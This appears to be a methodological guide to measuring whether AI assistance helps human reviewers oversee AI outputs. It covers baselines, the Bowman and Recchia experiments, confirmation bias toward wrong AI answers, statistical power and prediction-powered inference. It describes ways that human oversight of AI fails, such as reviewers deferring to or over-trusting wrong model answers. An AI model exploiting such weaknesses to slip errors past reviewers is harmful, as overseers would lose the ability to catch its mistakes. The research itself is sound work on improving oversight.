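Recchia and colleagues told participants that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". A participant could take this to mean 60% or 95%, and should act very differently in each case. If real reviewers would know the assistant's track record, researchers should tell participants its actual accuracy. Otherwise, researchers can ask participants before and after the task how many of the assistant's next 20 answers they expect to be right.

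Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each question to encourage them to try different ways of using the assistant. They list this among the study's limitations, because nobody reveals the answer in real oversight.

### What to compare the assistant with

A full comparison has five parts:

- *Unaided reviewers* judge comparable items without help. Their accuracy is needed to calculate uplift.
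- *The AI alone* gives its own verdicts. Researchers should use the best prompt they can find, since a weak prompt makes the people who work with the AI look better by comparison.
- *Deference* is the score of someone who copies whatever answer the assistant displayed. This equals the AI-alone baseline if everyone sees the same fixed verdict. In a chat, it can differ, because the answer may change with the wording of the question.
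- *Ordinary tools*, such as a search engine, are what reviewers would use if they didn't have the assistant.
- *The assistant under test* goes to reviewers who otherwise work under the same conditions.

Researchers can calculate the scores for the AI alone and for deference without recruiting participants. The ordinary-tools group costs more, and many studies leave it out.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, provides the most systematic evidence that beating unaided people isn't enough. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, the meta-analysis covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and compared people working with an AI to either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did significantly worse. It tended to lose accuracy on tasks that involved making a decision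 and to do better on tasks that involved creating something.

People and the AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If people get 60% right, the AI 80% and the two together 72%, a study without an AI-alone baseline would report an uplift of 12 points and miss that people had made the AI's answers worse.

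The meta-analysis is not specifically about reviewing language model outputs, and most of its experiments predate current models. When restricted to experiments from 2022 and 2023, it found no overall difference. The meta-analysis is still a good reason to compare people who use an assistant with the assistant alone.

Human review can be useful even when it scores below the AI alone. A company that collects verdicts to find its model's mistakes may learn something from a reviewer who is less accurate overall but catches some of those mistakes. It learns nothing from a reviewer who copies the model, however high that reviewer's score. The company can distinguish the two by comparing each reviewer's results with those of always deferring to the model.

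### An early success with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the best-known study in which people with an AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. They used a 52-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic and two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One set contained exam questions on many subjects from the MMLU benchmark. The other was the set of story questions with the five-minute limit.

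Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it. These are the average accuracies:

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The uplift was 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the stories. People with the model also beat the model alone with its best prompt by about 10 points on both sets. With the simple prompt, their lead looks like 18 points. The best prompt had the model reason step by step 20 times and then answer from the reasoning that a scoring model rated highest. For the exam questions, this prompt also included five sample questions with answers, which Bowman and colleagues say may make the baseline artificially strong.

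The figures for people cover four of the five participants on each set. The researchers left out the fifth, who did much better alone than the others (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories), because the experiment was meant for people who know less than the model. Including these two people would have raised average unaided accuracy to about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues say that leaving them out makes it harder to notice when the model doesn't help at all.

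Participants thought their questioning of the model had helped. They asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to check whether the model's answers stayed consistent. If this questioning explains the result, the result is encouraging, because people would be learning to tell when a more knowledgeable system is wrong.

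Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the exam questions. People may have answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answer on everything else. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best on the questions for which they sent the model no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference.

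A rough calculation shows that this strategy could produce the whole result. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will get about 57% right, as the unaided participants did. If they accept the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will get about 76% right. The aided participants got 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. With the simple prompt, the model probably does worse on the questions they don't know, although it scored above 57% when prompted well.

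The reanalysis doesn't establish that people used this strategy. People may send more messages about harder questions, which they would also get wrong more often regardless of how they used the model's replies. But the original experiment can't rule out the strategy either. The strategy also stops working as models improve, because fewer questions remain that the person can answer and the model can't.

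### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-option questions that few participants could answer alone. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or medicine, and Lojban. In both experiments, the AI answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, one of which GPT-3.5 had got wrong beforehand. They gave their own guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They couldn't look anything up elsewhere. The instructions recommended the questioning techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found helpful. Half also saw two arguments written by the AI, one for each option, before chatting.

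| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People's first guess | 55% |
| After chatting | 69% |
| After chatting, with the two arguments | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

People improved a great deal on their first guesses. Those who only chatted did significantly worse than GPT-3.5 alone, while those who also saw the arguments did about as well as it did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

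People ended up right in 72 (37.5%) of the 192 cases in which GPT-3.5's earlier answer was wrong. Together with their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where GPT-3.5 had been right, and wrong in the other 100 or so. They resemble the careful reviewer in the invented example because they corrected fewer wrong answers than the number of right answers they lost.

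Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong answer. In 20, GPT-3.5's replies had supported the right answer at some point, so people only had to go along with it. In 40, people drew out contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the answer from those replies, or did both. This is evidence that some questioning works, though the researchers doubt it would work on a model whose false claims were consistent with each other.

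People who saw the two arguments were more accurate than the others on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it shows how a benefit can be missed in the average accuracy across all questions when GPT-3.5 got only a quarter of them wrong.

The second experiment was much longer and more realistic. Each of 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 per question. They first estimated how likely each option was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of web research without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

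For one item, people had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, which was *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. GPT-4 translated these as "cry" and "scream" and chose the option with *klaku*. The first question it listed for the reviewer was what exactly each word means.

The lists did not help. People who received them got 73% right and those who didn't got 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the first wave of 67 participants, the group with the lists did significantly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. The second wave, which offered a $15 bonus for each right answer on most of the questions and gave people more freedom over how long to spend, showed no such difference. Given the overall result and how little people's scores varied, a benefit of more than a point or two is unlikely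 on these 48 questions.

One reason may be that the lists weren't very good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Like the CriticGPT study's result on hard programming problems, where the critic failed, this result is weak evidence of how people would use better assistance.

Ten other people answered the same questions with web search and no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Without this group, the second experiment would have looked like a success for GPT-4, since people were right only slightly more often than chance before they saw its answer and about 74% of the time at the end. Web search alone seems to have helped about as much.

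In the search-only group, two people scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Among the 106, most scores were within a few points of GPT-4's 75%. GPT-4's answers may have helped the people who were weakest at research and held back the strongest. This is only a possibility, because the search-only group had just ten people and the researchers didn't assign them at random. The group's true average could easily be 8 points higher or lower. It would be worth making this group as large as the others in a future study.

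### Becoming surer of a wrong answer

The most worrying result of the second experiment is that, on average, people became surer of GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

Their written explanations suggest how this happened. Many treated the absence of contrary evidence as support. One person, who became more confident in a wrong answer, said they had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another, who didn't fully understand the legal question, sided with the AI because it was usually right.

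Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They think people may have become more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims. An answer can contain several true statements and still be wrong, so checking it claim by claim can be misleading.

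However, other explanations are possible. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence for an answer, so people can reasonably become somewhat more confident in it if they expect their search to reveal any mistake. Alternatively, the web pages that laypeople find on these topics may support the wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who hadn't seen GPT-4's answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some people to research the question before they see the AI's answer. If those people also move towards the wrong option, the evidence they can find and understand is misleading them. If they don't, seeing the AI's answer first probably misled the others.

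Recchia and colleagues found no benefit from two simple forms of assistance, which they tested on two-option questions with non-experts. They did not try stronger methods, such as a debate with several rounds. They say their results provide little evidence about the prospects for scalable oversight in general, and that the bias may be weaker where outputs are easier to evaluate.

They recommend a stricter comparison for future studies, in which the control group sees the AI's answer and its argument for it, as theirs did. Reviewers usually see the AI's answer anyway, so a study should test whether a debate or a set of critiques adds anything to it. As of their 2026 paper, they knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with such a method than with a leading model's chosen answer and its argument for it. The debate experiments compared debate with a consultant that was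 wrong half the time, which is much easier to beat.

### What reviewers have to do

A study with good items and all the right comparisons can still mislead if its task differs too much from the real one. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with photographs of meals, a team that had only asked people to predict the AI's decisions would have been wrong about which explanations people prefer when they decide for themselves. Choosing an explanation based on those preferences would also have been a mistake, because the preferred explanation was less effective.

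Multiple-choice questions are simplified tasks too, and they make review easier in ways that may not carry over to real work. The two Lojban options differ by one word, so people know exactly where to look. Someone who reviews a translation at work sees only one version, and an error could be anywhere in it. A person who realises that the AI is wrong on a two-option question also knows the right answer, whereas a reviewer who rejects a legal memo still doesn't have a correct one.

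Asking for a first guess gives researchers an unaided score for every person on every item without a separate group, but it also changes the task. Reviewers at work usually see the AI's output before they have formed an opinion. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did worse if the AI gave its answer before they had tried the problem themselves, so a study that begins with a guess may make reviewers look more independent than they will be in practice. The gain from first guess to final answer also includes whatever people would have learned from the extra time and other tools, as the search-only group in the second experiment shows.

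In the most realistic design, people review whole outputs like the ones they will see at work, with their usual tools and time limits. They accept or reject each one and say what is wrong with it. This takes longer per item, and experts must mark the errors. A less demanding version can still be useful for early tests if researchers score people's decisions rather than rely on their opinions of the assistance. In the second experiment, one participant followed all of GPT-4's suggested research questions and became more confident in a wrong answer, yet called the questions useful and said they helped with understanding the topic.

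## How many reviewers and items a study needs

A study usually needs more reviewers than the raw number of judgements suggests, because a skilled reviewer tends to be right on many items and many reviewers tend to get the same hard items wrong.

### Who the reviewers are

Participants should know about as much as the people who will later use the assistant, and if those people vary in experience, the sample should too. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* recruited four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents. It included more residents because the researchers expected them to differ more from one another.

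Training makes reviewers more consistent. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), doctors rated AI-written summaries of medical records. Senior doctors first rated three example cases, which the researchers used in a live training session. The raters then had practice days, when they could ask questions and disagree, and rated three more cases on their own. They started on the full dataset only after the researchers confirmed that they agreed with each other. But if a study of uplift trains its reviewers this much, its results apply to reviewers with that level of training, which few workplaces provide.

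Both groups need the same practice at the task itself, or the unaided group may do worse for reasons unrelated to the assistant. People who use the assistant also need to learn how it works. None of the five readers in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* had used the AI software before, so each completed a standard training session first.

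Researchers can screen out people who are careless or who know too much, but they should do it before deciding who gets the assistant. If Bowman and colleagues had given a short unaided test at the start, they would not have had to exclude their best participants after seeing the scores.

Pay affects what reviewers aim for. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of incentive schemes in studies of human-AI decisions, recommends designing the scheme around the study's goals and documenting it. A flat fee rewards speed. A bonus for every right decision gives people a reason to check, but if the assistant is right 95% of the time, copying it earns nearly the whole bonus. If the goal is to catch rare errors, researchers can pay more for a caught error than for a correct approval and deduct pay for rejecting sound work.

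Instructions matter because participants may not do the task the researchers intend. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 people who had graded student tests in programming or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to 82 answers, and they received a sample solution. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to oversee the system and identify possible errors.

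Twenty minutes allowed less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants nevertheless started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. They later said this was inefficient and that they could not have checked everything. One said the format of the answers had made them fall back into their old habits of grading exams.

People who discussed better ways to check the AI's grading had different ideas of what the task was. Some wanted to find points that the AI should not have awarded, others wanted to find students it had failed unfairly, and some suggested checking whatever was easiest or most fun. In a study of whether AI assistance helps reviewers, someone who looked only for unfair fails would leave every overgenerous grade in place, and the researchers would count those as mistakes. Instructions should therefore say which errors count, whether the reviewer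 has to check everything, and how much time there is.

The workshops did not measure accuracy, and their 12 participants had little or no experience of grading with AI, so the findings can't show how practised overseers behave. Two of the four groups designed an interface without an accept-or-reject decision for each test, so that users would not feel they had to regrade every test. This could work well in practice, but a study that used it would have to record which answers people opened, because researchers could not otherwise tell an answer someone had approved from one nobody had read.

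### One condition each, or all of them

Each reviewer can work with the assistant, without it, or both ways. If everyone works both ways, researchers can compare each person's results with and without the assistant, so differences in skill between reviewers largely cancel out.

Medical imaging studies often have every reader judge every case under every condition. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* calls this the most common design and the most efficient for a given number of readers and cases. The risk is that readers remember a case. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, researchers often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, for example, six readers judged half the scans with AI and half without it, then did the reverse a month later.

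A month may not be long enough for reviewers to forget AI outputs. A programmer who spent fifty minutes finding a bug will probably recognise it. It is safer to give each reviewer some items with the assistant and different items without it, and to vary which items come with the assistant from one reviewer to the next. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, on prostate cancer, used roughly this design in its first session. Each of 16 readers had 30 of the 480 cases, 15 with AI and 15 without.

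Even when each condition uses different items, one condition can change how people behave in the next, an effect called *carry-over*. If an assistant repeatedly points out the same kind of security hole, reviewers may start to look for it on their own, which would raise their unaided accuracy and shrink the measured uplift. They could also get used to the help and check less carefully once it is gone.

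Having half the reviewers start without the assistant balances out the effects of practice. It doesn't remove carry-over, because reviewers who start with the assistant may learn something from it that the others can't learn by starting without it. A break between conditions doesn't help much if what carries over is knowledge. Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing reviewers on their first block of items only, before anyone has switched. If they expect the assistant to teach reviewers a lot, they should assign each reviewer to one condition and recruit more reviewers.

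### Why 1,000 judgements can count as 345

Suppose a study has two groups, or *arms*, one with the assistant and one without. In each arm, 50 reviewers judge 20 items each, for a total of 1,000 judgements, and about 70% are right. If the judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the arms would be about 4.0 percentage points.

But judgements by the same person are related. If someone has got most of the first ten items wrong, they will probably do badly on the next ten too, so those add less information than ten judgements from a new person would. The *within-reviewer correlation* measures the strength of this relationship. If average accuracy is 70%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that reviewers' underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

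The *design effect* is the factor by which correlation between a reviewer's judgements inflates the variance of an arm's average. With *m* judgements per reviewer and a correlation of *r*, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 20 judgements per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 judgements give about as much information as 345 independent ones. The margin of error is about 6.8 points instead of 4.0.

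The same formula shows why it is better to add reviewers than to give each one more items:

| Reviewers per arm | Items per reviewer | Judgements per arm | Worth this many independent ones | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 345 | 6.8 points |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 408 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 690 | 4.8 points |

Doubling the number of items that the same 50 people judge narrows the margin by only half a point. Even with an unlimited number of items, the margin would not fall below 5.7 points.

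With a margin of 6.8 points, the study would still miss a true uplift of 6.8 points about half the time. The true uplift would have to be about 9.8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is the usual standard for *statistical power*. Detecting an uplift of 5 points with the same reliability would take about 190 reviewers per arm.

Having each reviewer work both with and without the assistant narrows the margin considerably. If the same 100 people each judged ten items with the assistant and ten without, and skill affected both equally, the margin would fall from 6.8 points to 3.8. In practice, some people gain more from an assistant than others. If a person's results with and without it were only half as strongly related as results under the same condition, the margin would be about 4.8 points. The 3.8 and 4.8 figures both assume no carry-over between conditions.

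The calculation so far ignores variation between items. If all 100 reviewers judge the same 20 items, differences in difficulty affect both arms equally and cancel out of the uplift. But an assistant helps more with some items than with others, and 20 items are a small sample of those it will be used on. If its true uplift varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points, this adds a margin of error of about 6.6 points, which adding reviewers cannot reduce. In the original example, the combined margin is about 9.5 points. If the two arms had different items, differences in difficulty would widen it further.

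A *mixed-effects model* accounts for reviewers and items together. For a right-or-wrong judgement, it usually has this form:

> log-odds of a right decision = baseline + effect of the assistant + reviewer + item + the item's own response to the assistant

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The reviewer term is positive for people who do better than average and negative for those who do worse. The item term is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. The last term applies only to aided judgements and allows the assistant's effect to vary between items. If reviewers work both with and without the assistant, the model needs a similar term for reviewers, since some will benefit more than others.

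The model treats these reviewers and items as samples from larger populations, so its margin of error covers new reviewers and items of the same kind. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025) explain in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* that including both sources of variation lets researchers generalise beyond the specific items they tested. The estimated effect is in log-odds, so researchers have to convert it into percentage points to report uplift.

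Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend using simulation to estimate the power of such a model, because there is no practical formula for it. Researchers choose plausible values for the effect and for the variation between reviewers and items, ideally from a pilot or a published study. They then generate about a thousand simulated datasets from these values and analyse each one as they would the real data. The share of datasets with a significant result is the estimated power. They can repeat the process with different numbers of reviewers or items.

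Rules of thumb from other fields don't transfer easily. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people who each respond to 40 words. At fifty minutes per program, as in the CriticGPT study, 1,600 reviews would take over 1,300 hours per condition. The mammography study quotes advice to use only "at least 4 readers, and preferably more" for results to generalise to both readers and cases. Four may be tolerable for specialists who each read hundreds of scans under both conditions, but it would be far too few for crowdworkers who judge 20 items each.

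### Deciding on the analysis beforehand

Researchers who decide how to analyse their results after seeing them can easily find an uplift that isn't there. *Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. For a study of an assistant, the plan should state the main comparison, how to score a decision, whom to exclude, how many reviewers to recruit and when to stop.

The stopping rule can change a study's conclusion. If Recchia and colleagues had stopped their second experiment after the first wave of participants, they would have reported that the AI's list of questions made people less accurate.

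A study with many conditions is also likely to produce false positives. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, which form 45 pairs. If none of the conditions really differed, 45 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 90% of the time. The real risk is lower because some pairs share conditions, but it is still high.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. Suppose researchers compare three assistants with unaided review and get p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.030. Bonferroni's limit is 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017, so only the first assistant passes. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 3, the next with 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last with 0.05, so all three pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected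 share of false findings among the significant ones, which suits early screening of many assistants. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies these corrections to every comparison that researchers ran, because counting only the reported ones would make the correction too weak.

Correcting for multiple comparisons rightly makes small studies less conclusive. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested eight prompts for a small language model on a task with known answers, which gave 28 pairs to compare. Choosing the prompt with the highest score on 20 random items picked an inferior one 43% of the time. After correction, 20 items were enough to rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of repeated samples, while 80 items were enough in 97%. A team that can run only a small study with people should therefore test just one or two assistants.

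### Using a model to save on human ratings

A simulated reviewer can't replace people, since its errors are too hard to predict, but it can reduce the number of human judgements that a study needs. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works like this:

1. The model judges every item.
2. Researchers choose some of the items at random, and people judge those as well.
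3. On the items that both have judged, researchers calculate the average difference between people's results and the model's. They add it to the model's average on the remaining items.

Suppose a simulated reviewer gets 82% of 1,000 items right. On another 100 random items, it gets 80% right and people get 71%. The simulation overestimates people's accuracy by 9 points on those 100 items, so the corrected estimate for people is 82 − 9 = 73%.

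The ratings can also be grades that a model gives to written work, such as reviewers' explanations of what is wrong with an output. The mathematics is the same. Let *y* be the human rating of an item and *f* the model's, with *n* items that have both and *N* that have only the model's:

> estimate = average of *f* over the *N* items + average of (*y* − *f*) over the *n* items
>
> variance = Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*

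The estimate is correct on average, even if the model is biased, as long as researchers chose the *n* items at random. The first part of the variance is small when *N* is large, so precision depends mostly on how much the gap between *y* and *f* varies across items.

The correction can give a less precise estimate than the human judgements alone. Suppose that on the 100 shared items, people and the model are both right on 63 and both wrong on 12. Only people are right on 8, and only the model is right on 17. Although they match on 75% of the items, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, compared with about 8.9 points for the 100 human judgements alone.

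The solution is to give the model less weight. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, describe a version that multiplies the corrected estimate by a weight *w* and the plain human average by 1 − *w*. The best weight and the resulting variance are:

> *w* = Cov(*y*, *f*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)]
>
> variance = Var(*y*)/*n* × [1 − *ρ*²/(1 + *n*/*N*)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between human and model ratings. With the best weight, the variance is never higher than with the human ratings alone. In the example, *w* is about 0.35, *ρ*² is about 0.12 and the margin falls to 8.4 points. The 1,000 simulated judgements add as much information as 12 more human judgements would.

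Arawjo ran simulations to find out when the method is worthwhile, and recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4, which increases the effective number of human ratings by about half. Below 0.2, the gain is negligible. He also recommends at least 30 human ratings per condition, and refuses to calculate results from fewer than 15. Researchers should use separate data to adjust the model's prompt, because if they use the items that people have judged, the model will look more accurate than it is and the correction will be too small.

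### How many human ratings are left

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a way to plan a two-stage study. A model first rates all *N* items, then people rate a random share *π* of them. Because the researchers choose *π*, they know every item's chance of getting a human rating, and the estimate remains valid even if the model predicts human ratings badly.

Planning starts from *n*\*, the number of human ratings that the study would need without a model. If *R*² is the squared correlation from a pilot, the two designs are equally precise when:

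> *N*/*n*\* = 1 + (1 − *R*²)(1 − *π*)/*π*

Kim's example has *n*\* = 200 and *R*² = 0.7. If the model rates 2,000 items, *π* is about 3.2%, so people need to rate 65. Additional model ratings help less and less, because the number of human ratings can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here.

A study can also have people rate more of the kinds of item where the model is less reliable. In another of Kim's examples, half of 1,000 items have an *R*² of 0.8 and the other half 0.3. The cheapest design that matches 200 human ratings has people rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the less reliable half. The advantage over spreading the ratings evenly was only about 13% at most in the cases Kim tried.

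A pilot that overestimates *R*² leads to too few human ratings. An *R*² of 0.7 also looks optimistic for people's decisions. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. Together, they gave no more information than 11,275 human decisions would have, which implies an *R*² of about 0.12. With that value, Kim's example would need about 178 human ratings instead of 65.

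These formulas also treat human ratings as independent. If each reviewer gives several ratings, the design effect still applies, and a model that predicts only which items are hard does not account for differences between reviewers.

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much any such method can save. They consider a model under evaluation whose outputs are either right or wrong, and a second model that judges them. Let *b* be the share of outputs that are right, and let *agreement* be how often the judge's verdict matches the truth. If agreement is at least 50% but no higher than *b*, then *ρ*² is at most 0.5. No unbiased method that combines the two sets of ratings can then do better than doubling the number of true ratings, however many verdicts the judge gives. (This covers methods that use only the ratings and ignore the content of the items.)

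High agreement with the truth doesn't by itself make a judge useful. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. A judge that marks every answer right agrees with the truth 90% of the time but adds no information. A judge that finds all ten mistakes but also marks ten right answers wrong has the same 90% agreement, yet with its help each true rating is as informative as 1.8 true ratings without it.

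The saving can be more than twofold when judging is much easier than the task, or when a strong judge evaluates a much weaker model. In tests with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found more than a twofold saving only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts gives a somewhat larger saving, but for prediction-powered inference, the twofold limit still holds if the judge's agreement, measured with suitably calibrated probabilities, is no higher than *b*.

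The proof works for any two right-or-wrong scores, so it also applies to reviewers. Here *b* is the share of items that people judge correctly, and agreement is how often the simulated reviewer and people are both right or both wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, people were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o made the same decision 67.9% of the time. These figures meet the conditions, so the saving could not be more than twofold. The actual saving would have been much smaller. With GPT-4o right 69.8% of the time, *ρ*² is about 0.06, so even unlimited simulated judgements would have been only as useful as collecting about 6% more human judgements.

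### People in both arms

A simulated reviewer can be wrong by different amounts about aided and unaided accuracy, so researchers have to measure its error separately in each arm. In this invented example, it overestimates people's accuracy in both arms, but more so in the aided one:

| | Unaided | Aided | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Simulated reviewer | 70% | 84% | 14 points |
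| Simulated reviewer, corrected with unaided people only | 60% | 74% | 14 points |
| Simulated reviewer, corrected in both arms | 60% | 66% | 6 points |

A team that already has plenty of data on unaided reviewers still needs data from people who have used the assistant. Without it, the team can't find out that the simulated reviewer is 18 points too high in the aided arm. Using the unaided data to correct both arms subtracts 10 points from each average, which leaves the uplift more than twice as large as it should be.

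The error can also hide a real effect. Arawjo constructed data in which a change to a writing assistant improved its feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 and shortened it. The model grading the feedback tended to give longer text higher scores, so it rated the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. A person then graded a random 15 of the 60 items in both versions. Correcting the model's scores with these grades gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Before the correction, the model had looked trustworthy because it scored 0.83 on a standard measure of agreement with the human grades.

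Even when overall agreement is high, a small bias that differs between conditions is enough to create a false effect. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a model scored 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a level of agreement many researchers would call almost perfect. Tests on its uncorrected ratings still found a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time.

Each arm needs its own random sample of human ratings, large enough to correct that arm's average, so a design that needs 65 human ratings for one average needs at least 130 for an uplift. If the same items appear in both arms, people should judge the same random subset in each to keep the comparison paired. Even then, the uplift will be less precise than either average unless the paired results are closely related.

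Predictions made before the study starts can be used more freely. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) treats a model's prediction for each participant as background information, like age or experience. If the model has no data on who gets the assistant or how anyone performs in the study, its errors can't favour either arm, and good predictions narrow the margin of error. But in the paper's example from a technology platform, the predictions added little beyond people's earlier results. For a review study, a short unaided test before the experiment may be just as useful, and it can also serve as the screening test.

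## Scoring the benefit when the assistant is right and when it is wrong

However precisely a study measures uplift, a single average can't show whether reviewers used the assistant's good advice and resisted its mistakes. That takes two numbers, the reviewers' accuracy on items where the assistant is right and their accuracy where it is wrong. Together they give the average:

> aided accuracy = *p* × accuracy where the assistant is right + (1 − *p*) × accuracy where it is wrong

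Here *p* is the assistant's own accuracy on the test items. Researchers can split unaided reviewers' results in the same way, because they know what verdict the assistant gave on each item even if those reviewers never saw it. Subtracting one from the other gives the uplift:

> uplift = *p* × change where the assistant is right + (1 − *p*) × change where it is wrong

Suppose reviewers on their own get 70% right on both kinds of item. With an assistant, they get 85% right where it is right and 40% where it is wrong, a gain of 15 points and a loss of 30. The uplift then depends on how often the assistant is right:

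| Assistant is right on | Unaided | Aided | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of items | 70% | 62.5% | −7.5 points |
| 67% of items | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 80% of items | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| 95% of items | 70% | 83% | 13 points |

The break-even value of *p*, the share of cases in which the assistant is right, is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 30 ÷ 45, or about 67%. A study at that accuracy would find that the assistant made no overall difference, even though it changed many decisions.

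The table leaves out the likelihood that reviewers would trust a better assistant more, so the formula is safest for small changes in *p*.

### One assistant, shown in nine ways

The DeepMind experiments on AI-written sentences apply this split most thoroughly. Jain and colleagues first used the AI's confidence to decide whether the AI or people should judge each sentence. They sampled up to 50 verdicts per sentence from a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, took the majority verdict, and used the share of samples that agreed with it as the confidence. They kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the 1,918, to people.

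On the full set, a majority vote of about five unaided people per sentence was right 84.7% of the time, about 10 points more than individuals but less than the AI's 87.7%. Routing the sentences between the AI and the majority vote raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, which may slightly overstate the accuracy. In a later wave with new ratings, the best cut-off was only 0.1 points more accurate than the 62% one.

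In a second wave, they tested whether the AI's notes would help people with the low-confidence sentences. One group worked without help and nine saw different parts of the notes, with an average of 72 people per group. Six saw various combinations of the evidence and reasoning, the verdicts, and the confidence score. Two saw only the search results, with or without selected quotations. The last group saw two sets of notes side by side that argued for opposite verdicts, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

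| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Opposing sets of notes | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

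(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row, using the formula.)

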